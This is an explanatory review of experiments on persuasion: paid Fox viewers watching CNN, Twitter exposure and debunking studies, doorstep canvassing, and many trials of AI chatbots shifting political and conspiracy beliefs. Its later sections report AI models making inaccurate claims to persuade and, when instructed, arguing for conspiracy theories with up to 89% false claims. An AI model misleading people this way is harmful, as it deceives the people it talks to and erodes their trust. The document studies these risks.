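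Only those who said yes entered the trial. The 763 participants had an average age of 54 and watched about 14 hours of Fox's evening programmes a week, according to *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022). Of these, 92% called themselves Republicans, according to the journalism magazine CJR (2022). Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 people and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox for four weeks that September, two months before the presidential election. The other 459 received no such offer. The researchers quizzed people about the programmes to check that they were watching, and the average score was 12.4 out of 15.

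The paid participants watched 5.8 hours a week, or about 23 hours in all, at a cost of roughly $350 each. Three days after the payments ended, they were less likely than the control group to believe that Democrats were trying to steal the election with fraudulent postal ballots, or that Joe Biden wanted to abolish all funding for the police. They were also more supportive of voting by mail, and agreed less, by 0.20 standard deviations, that Fox would report it if Trump did something bad.

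Attitudes moved much less. Feelings towards Trump cooled by about 3 points on a 100-point scale. Views on policing, climate change and race hardly changed, and the researchers found no effect on how people voted. Similarly, in the example of Ruth, her belief about crime could fall a long way without much affecting her support for more police.

Broockman and Kalla were surprised that these viewers changed their views at all, since Trump had spent years telling them not to trust CNN. They attribute the change to each network leaving out news that embarrasses its own side. CNN gave these viewers facts they had never heard, such as how much higher infection rates were in the United States than in other countries. Repeating a case that someone already knows and rejects adds little, but these viewers may have had no answer ready for facts that were new to them.

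Two months later, Lempinen reports, most participants had stopped watching CNN, and their viewing and opinions were almost back to where they had started. The changes in opinion may have faded because people forgot what they had seen, as happens in survey experiments, or because they were hearing the opposite view on Fox again. The trial can't separate these two explanations, since nearly everyone returned to Fox.

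Participants listened for a month while they were paid to, and some of them revised their beliefs in that time, but the experience evidently did little to make them more willing to listen without payment. They came to like Fox less but didn't come to like CNN more.

The trial leaves out everyone who turned down the offer at the start. These people may have been the most hostile to CNN, and nobody knows whether watching 23 hours of it would have persuaded them.

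### Opposing voices on Twitter

The sociologist Christopher Bail and his colleagues tried something similar on Twitter, with a less encouraging result. In *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (2018), they recruited Democrats and Republicans who used the site at least three times a week. They offered a random selection of them $11 to follow an automated account for a month. Each day it reposted 24 messages from politicians, commentators, news outlets and campaign groups on the other side. Participants could earn more by answering weekly questions about the messages, and by naming the animal in pictures that the account posted and then deleted before each survey.

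Republicans who followed the liberal account became more conservative. The shift was about 0.1 standard deviations across all Republicans who received the offer, and an estimated shift of nearly 0.6 for those who followed the account most faithfully. Democrats who followed the conservative account became slightly more liberal, but that could be due to chance.

This field experiment, which had a control group, is some of the better evidence that hearing the other side can backfire. In the CNN trial, however, Republicans moved toward the other side's views after a month of opposing news.

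The two studies measured different outcomes and used different content. Bail and colleagues asked about general political values, such as how much the government should regulate business, while the clearest changes in the CNN trial were in beliefs about particular events. A feed of posts by leading Democrats contains some information, but it also keeps reminding a Republican that the posters belong to the other party. Coppock distinguishes such group cues from information, and cues from the other party often push people away. A television news programme also has more time to report what happened than a short post, which often has room only for a judgement.

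Mohsen Mosleh and his colleagues tested what happens when a stranger corrects someone directly and without being asked. This is much closer to what happened to Ruth than Bail's experiment, in which nobody received a personal reply. Their 2021 paper, *Perverse Downstream Consequences of Debunking*, reports an experiment on 2,000 Twitter users who had shared one of 11 false political stories. The researchers used automated accounts that looked like ordinary people's to reply politely that the story might not be true and link to Snopes, a fact-checking website. They randomized when each user received the reply, so they could compare users who had just been corrected with users who had not yet been corrected.

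In the next 24 hours, the corrected users reposted material from sources that were about 1% lower in quality and about 1% more partisan, and the reposts contained about 3% more toxic language. The posts they wrote themselves showed no clear change.

These effects are tiny, and they don't show whether the correction changed anyone's belief in the story, because Mosleh and colleagues only observed what people shared. Someone could accept that the story was false, feel humiliated, and repost something angry. The researchers suggest that a public correction makes people think about their standing with others, which distracts them from whether what they share is accurate.

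Another Twitter experiment by some of the same researchers supports this. They sent users a private message asking how accurate a single non-political headline was, without telling them they had made a mistake. Afterwards, the sources these users shared were slightly more reliable. The comparison isn't exact, because the messages differed in more than privacy, but it suggests that a stranger who wants Ruth to be more careful might do better with a private question than with even a polite public correction.

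### Campaigns and conversations on the doorstep

Political campaigns often contact people who didn't ask to hear from them. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine of their own. The experiments tested whether visits, telephone calls, letters and advertisements changed which candidate people supported. The best estimate of the average effect in a general election was zero.

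A failure to reach people can't explain this, because researchers can record who answered a visit or call, and the estimates are for people the campaign spoke to. Many of them opened the door, listened for a minute or two and kept supporting the same candidate.

Kalla and Broockman found that campaigns could persuade people in primary elections and in votes on ballot measures, where party labels don't decide most people's votes. They also found that contact several months before a general election sometimes persuaded people at first, but the effect had disappeared by election day. By the autumn of an election year, a typical voter knows each candidate's party and has heard the main arguments repeatedly, so a canvasser, unlike CNN in the trial with Fox viewers, has little to add.

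The same two researchers had already found a lasting effect from a different kind of visit. For *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), they studied canvassers in Miami who were trying to reduce prejudice against transgender people after the county extended its anti-discrimination law to protect them. In conversations of about ten minutes, the canvassers asked for the voter's opinion and listened without arguing. They then asked the voter to remember a time when others had judged them for being different, and asked whether that helped them see what transgender people go through.

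Broockman and Kalla compared people who answered the door to these canvassers with people who answered to canvassers talking about recycling. The first group's feelings towards transgender people became warmer, by more than Americans' feelings towards gay men and lesbians had between 1998 and 2012, and the difference was still there three months later. Their support for the anti-discrimination law also rose, even after they had seen an opposing advertisement.

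Very few people got as far as the doorstep, though:

| Stage of the Miami study | People | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Received a letter about an online survey | 68,378 | |
| Completed the first survey | 1,825 | 2.7% |
| Came to the door when a canvasser called | 501 | 27% |

The first loss reflects people's reluctance to take surveys more than their reluctance to talk to canvassers, since the letter didn't mention a conversation about transgender people. The second is a fairer measure of the canvassers' reach, and 27% is very high by internet standards. The comparison includes everyone who came to the door, even those who cut the conversation short, so the results aren't inflated by leaving those people out. But the 501 had all filled in a survey about their views, and people who never answer such letters may be less patient with canvassers too.

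These studies don't show that long conversations work and short ones don't, because the Miami canvassers weren't trying to change anyone's vote, and prejudice against a group that many voters had rarely thought about may be easier to change than party loyalty. In 2020, Kalla and Broockman reported further experiments, with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters, that tested different parts of the conversation. On immigration, canvassers who only gave arguments had no detectable effect. Those who gave the same arguments but also exchanged personal stories with voters, without judging them, changed attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the change lasted at least four months.

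That is a much smaller effect than in Miami, and only about 2 points on a typical 100-point scale. It still matters for online arguments, because all these voters heard the case against their view from a person who had come to their home, and arguments alone had no effect on them. Paid readers of arguments usually change their views a little. The voters may have been more willing to revise their views once they had talked about their own lives and found that the canvasser wasn't there to judge them. A stranger in a forum thread can quickly post statistics but would find it much harder to have that kind of conversation.

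### How much depends on getting a hearing

Whether it is harder to get people to listen or to change their minds depends on the setting. Online, getting them to listen is usually harder. Fewer than 1% of the people reached by Chen and colleagues' advertisement sent the chatbot even two messages. Suppose 1 person in 100 pays attention to a political message, and it changes the minds of 5 in 100 of those, which is about the usual effect in survey experiments. The message then persuades 1 person in 2,000. If everyone paid attention, it would persuade 1 in 20, a hundred times as many. If still only 1 in 100 paid attention but the message convinced all of them, it would persuade 1 in 100, only 20 times as many.

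The hundredfold gain depends on the people who now ignore the message responding like those who notice it. The experiments in which people could refuse to listen suggest that people who avoid politics would respond about as much, but committed opponents would respond less.

In door-to-door canvassing, deciding what to say is harder than getting people to listen. Since 27% of people already come to the door, reaching everyone would increase the number persuaded less than fourfold. This is even more true on ChangeMyView, where posters have asked for the arguments and most still keep their view. In the last weeks of a general election, a larger audience would hardly help a campaign, because its effect on the people who do listen is close to zero.

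## Experiments with AI conversation partners: how far views move and for how long

When people agree to chat with an AI that argues against their view, their view typically moves 4 to 17 points on a 0-to-100 scale. Coppock puts the usual effect of a newspaper column or video advertisement at about 5 points. Most of the movement on policies and candidates fades within months, though changes in beliefs about conspiracy theories lasted longer in the best-known study.

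Nearly all of these experiments share a design. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, chat for several minutes with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and rate the statement again. The control group chats with the same kind of chatbot about something neutral.

Unlike people who read an article or watch a video, these participants can object. Someone writing an article about crime can't know that Ruth distrusts police figures in election years. A chatbot can ask why she doubts them and respond to her reasons.

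### Arguing with people about their own conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a hard test of persuasion, because many psychologists think people believe them to satisfy a need, such as for certainty or control, and will therefore ignore evidence. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected instead that earlier corrections had been too general. Believers often know a lot about their theory, and two people can believe the same one for different reasons.

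The researchers asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a single statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who started below 50 from the analysis. The model was then given the person's reasons and rating and instructed to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. The conversation had three rounds and took 8.4 minutes on average. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

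In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group. In the second, the difference was 12.3 points. Most people who discussed their theory still leaned towards it afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of them ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

Belief fell least, by about 6 points, among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world. This could be motivated reasoning, or they may have had more evidence for the chatbot to overcome. Either way, the drop is hard to reconcile with the idea that such people ignore evidence altogether.

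Costello and colleagues questioned participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and detected no fading in the effect. About 14% didn't complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had gone back to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

In 2026, the journal *Science* warned readers about problems with the paper. As Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had inconsistently applied their rules for including participants, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The figures above are the original ones. In the corrected data, which Costello and colleagues released that September, the main analysis covers 2,044 believers instead of 2,190. The average reduction in belief is still about 20% of the starting level and still lasts two months. Nyhan says in Retraction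 Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports a later experiment with 955 people, in which the conversations also reduced conspiracy beliefs when participants thought the AI was a human. This makes it less likely that believers were deferring to a machine that seemed neutral or all-knowing.

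### Voters and candidates

A chatbot can refute a conspiracy theory point by point, but a preference between two candidates usually rests on many beliefs and loyalties. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested whether chatbots could shift such preferences during real election campaigns.

Before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Vargiu and Nai's *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (2025). The AI was told to stay respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated political preferences. The conversations lasted about six minutes and moved support by nearly 4 points on a 100-point scale, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Science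 News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that chatbots moved Harris voters towards Trump and Trump voters towards Harris.

Views moved more in similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Lin and colleagues also found large effects on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. The human campaigners Kalla and Broockman studied also did better on ballot measures than in general elections. By late 2024, Americans had probably already heard most of what the chatbot could tell them about Trump.

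Still, 4 points is more than the zero that Kalla and Broockman estimated for human campaigners in such elections. One reason may be that their study measured which candidate people supported, while a preference scale also picks up shifts too small to change anyone's choice. Another may be that voters on a doorstep haven't agreed to take part, whereas Lin and colleagues' participants had, and they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) points out.

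### A contest with expert humans

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether a well-prepared person could do as well as the chatbots in these studies. Their study of 18,978 conversations, whose current version is titled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders.

Participants rated one of ten statements about British policy and then had a text conversation, typically lasting 14 minutes, with either an AI or a human. The researchers didn't tell them which. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

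Hackenburg and colleagues worked hard to find good human persuaders. They ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 ordinary people competed to change others' minds, and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They also hired canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

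| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect against control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople (132) | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners (87) | £24 an hour, about £8 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
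| Elite debaters (56) | £30 an hour, about £8.50 bonus per conversation, prizes up to £1,000 | 3 weeks' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching (43) | As before, with about £10 bonus per conversation | 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved attitudes by 13.9 points in the first two experiments, and by about 13 points when Hackenburg and colleagues pooled them with the experiment on canvassers.

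The coaching let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but the gain in persuasiveness was only about 1 point and could be due to chance.

No individual did better than the AI either. The highest estimate for a person was 9.9 points, for one of the coached debaters. The statistical method pulls individual estimates towards their group's average, which could hide an unusually persuasive person. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance alone would have produced about 16 if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

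The AI was also better at winning over opponents. Of the people who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. This is compatible with a 14-point shift, because someone who moves from 42 to 56 counts as a convert. A few people would also have crossed the middle without any persuasion, because answers drift, so the gap between AI and humans is more informative than the 48%.

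The format suited the AI because debaters normally speak to judges and canvassers talk to people face to face, whereas here they had to type and couldn't paste in anything they had written beforehand. The AI's lead seems to come largely from the number of checkable claims it could fit into a conversation. The contest therefore shows that AI is better than skilled people at persuading strangers by text, which is how most people argue on the internet, but not that a chatbot would be more persuasive than a friend or a canvasser at the door.

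### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their participants back. In the attitude experiments, 2,782 people rated the same statements again, typically about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which could be chance. If a chatbot had moved Ruth from 40 to 53 on one of these statements, she would be back at about 42.

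This helps with an old worry about survey experiments, that participants may give the answers they think the researchers want (a demand effect). Hackenburg and colleagues argue that people who had only been trying to please would be unlikely to still be doing it months later. That is convincing for the 2 points that lasted, but less relevant to the 11 that didn't. Some of those may have been politeness, and some may have come from arguments that were fresh in people's minds, as Zaller's model predicts. Others may have been real changes of view that people later forgot or heard rebutted.

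Demand effects are a poor explanation for the AI's lead over humans, though. People in both groups answered the same questions and didn't know for certain whether they were talking to an AI or a person, so a wish to please the researchers should have raised both groups' results by about the same amount.

Other studies of AI conversations have followed people for shorter periods. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, roughly a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

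| Study | Subject | Straight afterwards | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | A conspiracy theory the person believed | 16.8 points | No detectable fading after two months |
| Chen and colleagues | In-state tuition for undocumented immigrants | 13 points | 5 points after a month |
| Lin and colleagues | Harris or Trump | Nearly 4 points | About a third left after more than a month |
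| Hackenburg and colleagues | British policies | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after five to ten months |

Chen and colleagues measured the share of people who supported the policy, while the others measured average positions on a scale, so the results are not exactly comparable. Even so, the effect in the conspiracy study lasted unusually well. One possible reason is that people constantly hear both sides on taxes and immigration but may go months without hearing about a conspiracy theory they believed, so nothing strengthens the belief again. Facts that answer someone's own reasons may also have a longer-lasting effect than general arguments for a policy. Nobody has tested either explanation or checked how much of the conspiracy effect would remain after ten months.

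An effect that mostly disappears within a year could still matter if the conversation took place a week before an election. A persuader with a longer-term aim would have to keep talking to the same people. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain the effect or add to it.

### Which model, and in what format

Tadepalli summarises a 2025 meta-analysis that combined the results of seven experiments published between 2023 and 2025. On average, AI was about as persuasive as humans, but results varied widely between studies. The differences depended mostly on which model the researchers used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic.

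The best evidence comparing models is *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments in 2025. The topics were in-state tuition for undocumented immigrants and a $15 minimum wage. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

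In the second, the chatbots argued against each person's existing view. On the minimum wage, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over an extra 16.7% of people, OpenAI's GPT-5 14.5%, Google's Gemini 3 13.6% and xAI's Grok 4 10.7%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the gap between Claude and Grok is probably real, but chance could explain the gap between any model and the next one down.

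The instructions mattered at least as much as the model. Across both topics, GPT-5 had an effect of 20 points when instructed simply to persuade and 11 points when instructed to rely on information. Claude had a larger effect with the information instructions, at 20 points compared with 17. A single estimate of how persuasive AI is therefore tells readers little unless they also know which model and instructions were used.

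The evidence conflicts on whether conversation makes AI more persuasive. The meta-analysis suggests that it does, and the largest effects have all come from conversations. But Argyle (2025) compared different approaches directly and found that neither customised messages nor longer conversations with a chatbot worked better than a single basic argument, as Petrova (2026) reports in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*.

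These results may differ because Argyle used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are older than most of the models in the later studies. A conversation lets a persuader answer objections, and perhaps the earlier models weren't good enough at this to benefit. Or conversation may add less than it seems to, and a long, well-informed article from a newer model might do nearly as well. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't include such an article in their contest.

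### On the telephone

All these conversations took place in text. A study published in PNAS in late 2026, led by the political scientist Ethan Busby of Brigham Young University, used AI phone calls instead. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) explains that the researchers wanted to know why women often seem to have less political influence than men. An AI can make the same case in any voice, whereas a human speaker's voice is hard to separate from their way of arguing.

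The team recruited about 4,300 American adults in May and June 2025. Participants first answered three questions about government spending on national defence and three about aid to the poor. Each then received a call about one of these, chosen at random. According to Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper account, the calls lasted two or three minutes. The system turned the person's speech into text, passed it to GPT-4o and read out the reply in one of 14 synthetic voices. It asked what the person thought, then gave several arguments for the opposite view. Participants knew beforehand that they would be talking to an AI, though the caller didn't introduce itself as one.

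On average, people moved towards the AI caller's position. Some of this may be regression to the mean, because the AI always argued against the person's existing view. The researchers assigned male and female voices at random, so the comparison between voices doesn't have this problem. The two were about equally persuasive overall. People moved further on defence than on aid to the poor, and women moved further than men.

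The abstract of *The Sound of Persuasion* gives more weight to an exception. Female voices were less persuasive when they took positions that clash with stereotypes about women. Век describes this as a small effect from an exploratory subgroup analysis and says it needs further testing. Swire-Thompson and colleagues' review of the backfire effect is a good reason to wait for that testing.

The calls show that a chatbot can shift someone's answers by voice alone and in less than fourteen minutes. The experiment had no human callers, so we don't know whether AI has the same advantage over people in speech as it does in text. People listen much more slowly than they read, so an AI that persuades better by supplying more information might lose some of its advantage.

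### People who were paid to stay

Everyone in these experiments signed up for a study, and the surveys generally paid people for finishing. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for fourteen minutes. Participants could end the conversation after two turns, yet at least 95% of those matched with a partner gave a final rating. By contrast, fewer than 1% of the people reached by Chen and colleagues' advertisement wrote at least two messages.

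Hackenburg and colleagues also excluded people who failed a check of whether they were engaging with the conversation. This makes sense for comparing persuaders, but it means the 14-point effect was measured among people who paid attention. The researchers acknowledge that people who would never opt into such a conversation might respond differently. These people's views could move more or less, since people who avoid politics seem fairly easy to persuade once they listen, but committed partisans don't.

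People outside a study may also object to AI outreach itself. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) points out that most research on AI persuasion relies on forced exposure and ignores whether people think such outreach is legitimate. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

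## Experiments on why AI conversations persuade: facts, quantity and truth

When people agree to talk to a persuasive AI, they seem to be persuaded mostly by the information it gives them. An AI is much less persuasive when it has to argue without evidence. AIs that make more factual claims tend to persuade people more, though the claims don't have to be true.

### Taking the facts away

The AI in the 2024 conspiracy study gave people evidence, but it was also polite and patient, and the researchers had introduced it as neutral. Any of these could have lowered belief in the conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed them one at a time to see which mattered.

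Their first experiment had 1,290 American participants, who each believed a conspiracy theory and rated it at about 82 out of 100 on average. The researchers randomly assigned them to the original kind of conversation or to one of seven variations.

| What the researchers changed | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to be as brief as it could | 13.8 |
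| Warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |
| Left people's own evidence out of the statement they rated | 13.3 |
| Asked for the first rating before people explained their evidence | 10.3 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only removing the evidence made a detectable difference. Without it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. It often asked people to think about those affected by the events, such as victims of the September 11 attacks. Even the 3.8-point fall in belief may overstate the effect of this approach, because in a second experiment belief fell by 1.4 points among people who only discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs.

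When the researchers told the AI to inform instead of persuade, it gave about as much evidence as usual but made much less effort to build rapport. The brief version also kept most of the evidence and dropped the friendly talk. Both versions reduced belief at least as much as the usual one, so rapport can't have been essential. These results are better evidence than participants' own explanations, though most of those who changed their minds credited facts and logic.

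The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so warmth or apparent neutrality could still add a few points. The no-evidence version also removed several things at once, including sources, reasoning and direct answers to what people had said. The result shows that these matter together, but not that a bare fact would work by itself.

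Evidence seems to matter for political views too. Scientific American reports that the chatbots in Lin and colleagues' election experiments were less persuasive when they didn't back up their arguments with evidence.

### Friends who agree, and open minds

Kahan's theory suggests that people should hold most firmly to beliefs their friends share. In their second experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants how many people close to them agreed with the conspiracy theory. Among the quarter who reported the most agreement, the conversation still lowered belief by 7.3 points compared with the control group. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Kahan's theory. However, these people changed their minds where their friends couldn't see, so the result is weak evidence of what they would concede on a forum.

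The researchers also went back to the 2024 study, in which 623 participants answered questions about whether people should change their beliefs in response to evidence. Their answers are the closest measure of willingness to revise beliefs in these experiments. The AI's effect was about 12 points among people one standard deviation below average in open-mindedness and nearly 20 points among those one standard deviation above average.

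Open-minded people seem to change their views more, but others change theirs too. The link is tentative, because participants answered the questions on open-mindedness roughly 12 days after the conversation, and some may have called themselves open-minded because the AI had changed their minds. In one of the researchers' statistical tests, the data were about as likely without a link as with one.

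### More claims, more persuasion

If evidence matters, more of it might persuade people further. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested this and several other possibilities in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political positions. They also counted the fact-checkable claims in the conversations, meaning statements that someone could check against evidence, whether or not they are true.

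The researchers gave the AI one of eight instructions. It moved attitudes by 8.3 points on a 0-to-100 scale when told simply to be as persuasive as it could, and by 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. No other instruction did as well as the one about facts, and some did worse than simply asking the AI to persuade. Among the worst was deep canvassing, the non-judgemental style of conversation that had worked on doorsteps in Miami. Perhaps people care less about whether a machine judges them than whether a person does, or perhaps these models were bad at the technique.

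Instructions that led the AI to make more claims generally made it more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Across all combinations of model, instruction and training in the study, the number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

Personal information added surprisingly little to the AIs' persuasiveness. The researchers gave some of the AIs the person's initial attitude and written reasons for it, and also trained some on details such as age and party. This raised the persuasive effect by 0.4 points on average, and no method raised it by more than 1 point. But even an AI without this information could respond to what the person wrote during the conversation, so the result shows only that having a profile in advance adds little. It doesn't show that answering someone's actual reasons is pointless.

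Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive. By comparison, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o of roughly the same size, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training.

The researchers made a small model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. At each turn, the small model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and a second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the one most likely to persuade. A group that wanted a persuasive AI therefore wouldn't necessarily need a large budget or a leading AI company's permission.

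These gains came with lower accuracy. Overall, 81% of the AIs' claims were broadly accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were broadly accurate when it was told to use information, and 78% when it was given other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations would move attitudes by 15.9 points on average, and that 30% of their claims would be inaccurate.

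The falsehoods may not have made the AI more persuasive. An AI that tries to fit in as many claims as possible may run out of accurate ones. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

### Slowing the AI down

In the contest between AI and expert humans, the AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the elite debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half. As another test of whether quantity matters, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a version of the AI that waited about 92 seconds before each reply and wrote about 55 words.

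The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from about 4 points to an estimated 0.0, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The limits had cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

The limits also lowered people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned, each by about 12 points out of 100. Ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the partner understood them fell by only about half as much. This suggests that the limits mainly reduced the information people received.

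Among humans too, more claims went with more persuasion. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's views. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

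The number of claims doesn't easily explain one result. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by about 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of only about 4.6. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and did no better. The debaters may have chosen their claims well or had some other strength that the count doesn't measure. Since the limits changed the AI's speed, length and number of claims together, the experiment can't show that the AI lost its lead because it made fewer claims.

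Hackenburg and colleagues leave open why more claims should persuade people more, and suggest some possible reasons:

- Each claim may move people a little, so the effects add up.
- With more claims, there is a better chance that one of them is what this particular person finds convincing. This would resemble ChangeMyView, where posters changed their view more often when more people challenged them.
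- People may take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without weighing each argument.

If the list itself impresses people, they are using a shortcut that an AI can easily exploit. But if they are waiting for the one argument that answers their doubts, a well-informed human who finds it quickly might do nearly as well as an AI.

The brief conversations about conspiracy theories contained about 8.5 fewer claims than the full ones, and belief fell just as far. This doesn't settle the question, because at 0.3 points per claim, the missing claims would have reduced the effect by only about 2.6 points, too little for that experiment to detect reliably.

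In the contest, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion and the number of accurate claims for only 75%, so inaccurate claims apparently helped as well. Listeners barely noticed the inaccurate claims; whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). People who heard a larger number of inaccurate claims felt they had learned a lot, as did people who heard a larger number of accurate ones.

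### Arguing for conspiracy theories

These are only correlations, since nobody randomly assigned people to hear true or false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a direct test by having AI argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either that the theory was true or that it was false. About nine in ten of the theories were false, according to an AI fact-checker with web access. The AIs had permission to lie, except for the version told to be accurate.

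| AI | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

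When the AIs could lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. GPT-4o was about equally persuasive arguing for and against the theories, Gemini was better at arguing against them, and Claude was somewhat better at arguing for them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards for GPT-4o made little difference.

But Gemini told far more falsehoods than Claude and raised belief less. This doesn't prove that lying is no help, because the two models differ in many other ways, but it fits the earlier result that telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

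The AI did produce big changes of mind more often when it argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The AI could persuade many people that a false theory might have some truth to it, but it seldom made them firm believers.

Instructing GPT-4o to use accurate arguments cut its ability to mislead people by more than half and hardly affected its ability to correct them. In about 15% of the conversations, GPT-4o didn't argue for the theory and often argued against it, which lowered belief by 14 points. In the rest, it still raised belief, but only about 64% as much as without the instruction. The weaker arguments account for roughly 4 points of the 7-point drop in its misleading effect, and the refusals for the other 3.

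The accurate version could still mislead people because true statements can support a false conclusion. Suppose overall crime has fallen in Ruth's city but car theft has risen. An AI could lead her to believe that crime is up by describing the car thefts in detail and leaving out everything else, even though each of its claims would pass a fact-check.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction to promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, and belief in them fell by 14 points on average. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists being used this way, but the other three leading models in that experiment usually followed the instruction.

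People were also more careful about what they would say in public. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. Hearing the case against the theory cut the proportion who would post in its favour by about 24 percentage points, while hearing the case for it raised that proportion by no more than 9, even with the most effective model. They may have worried about looking foolish. If so, the fear of embarrassment that discourages people from conceding on a forum can also discourage them from spreading a rumour.

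### Tailoring, conversation and arguing back

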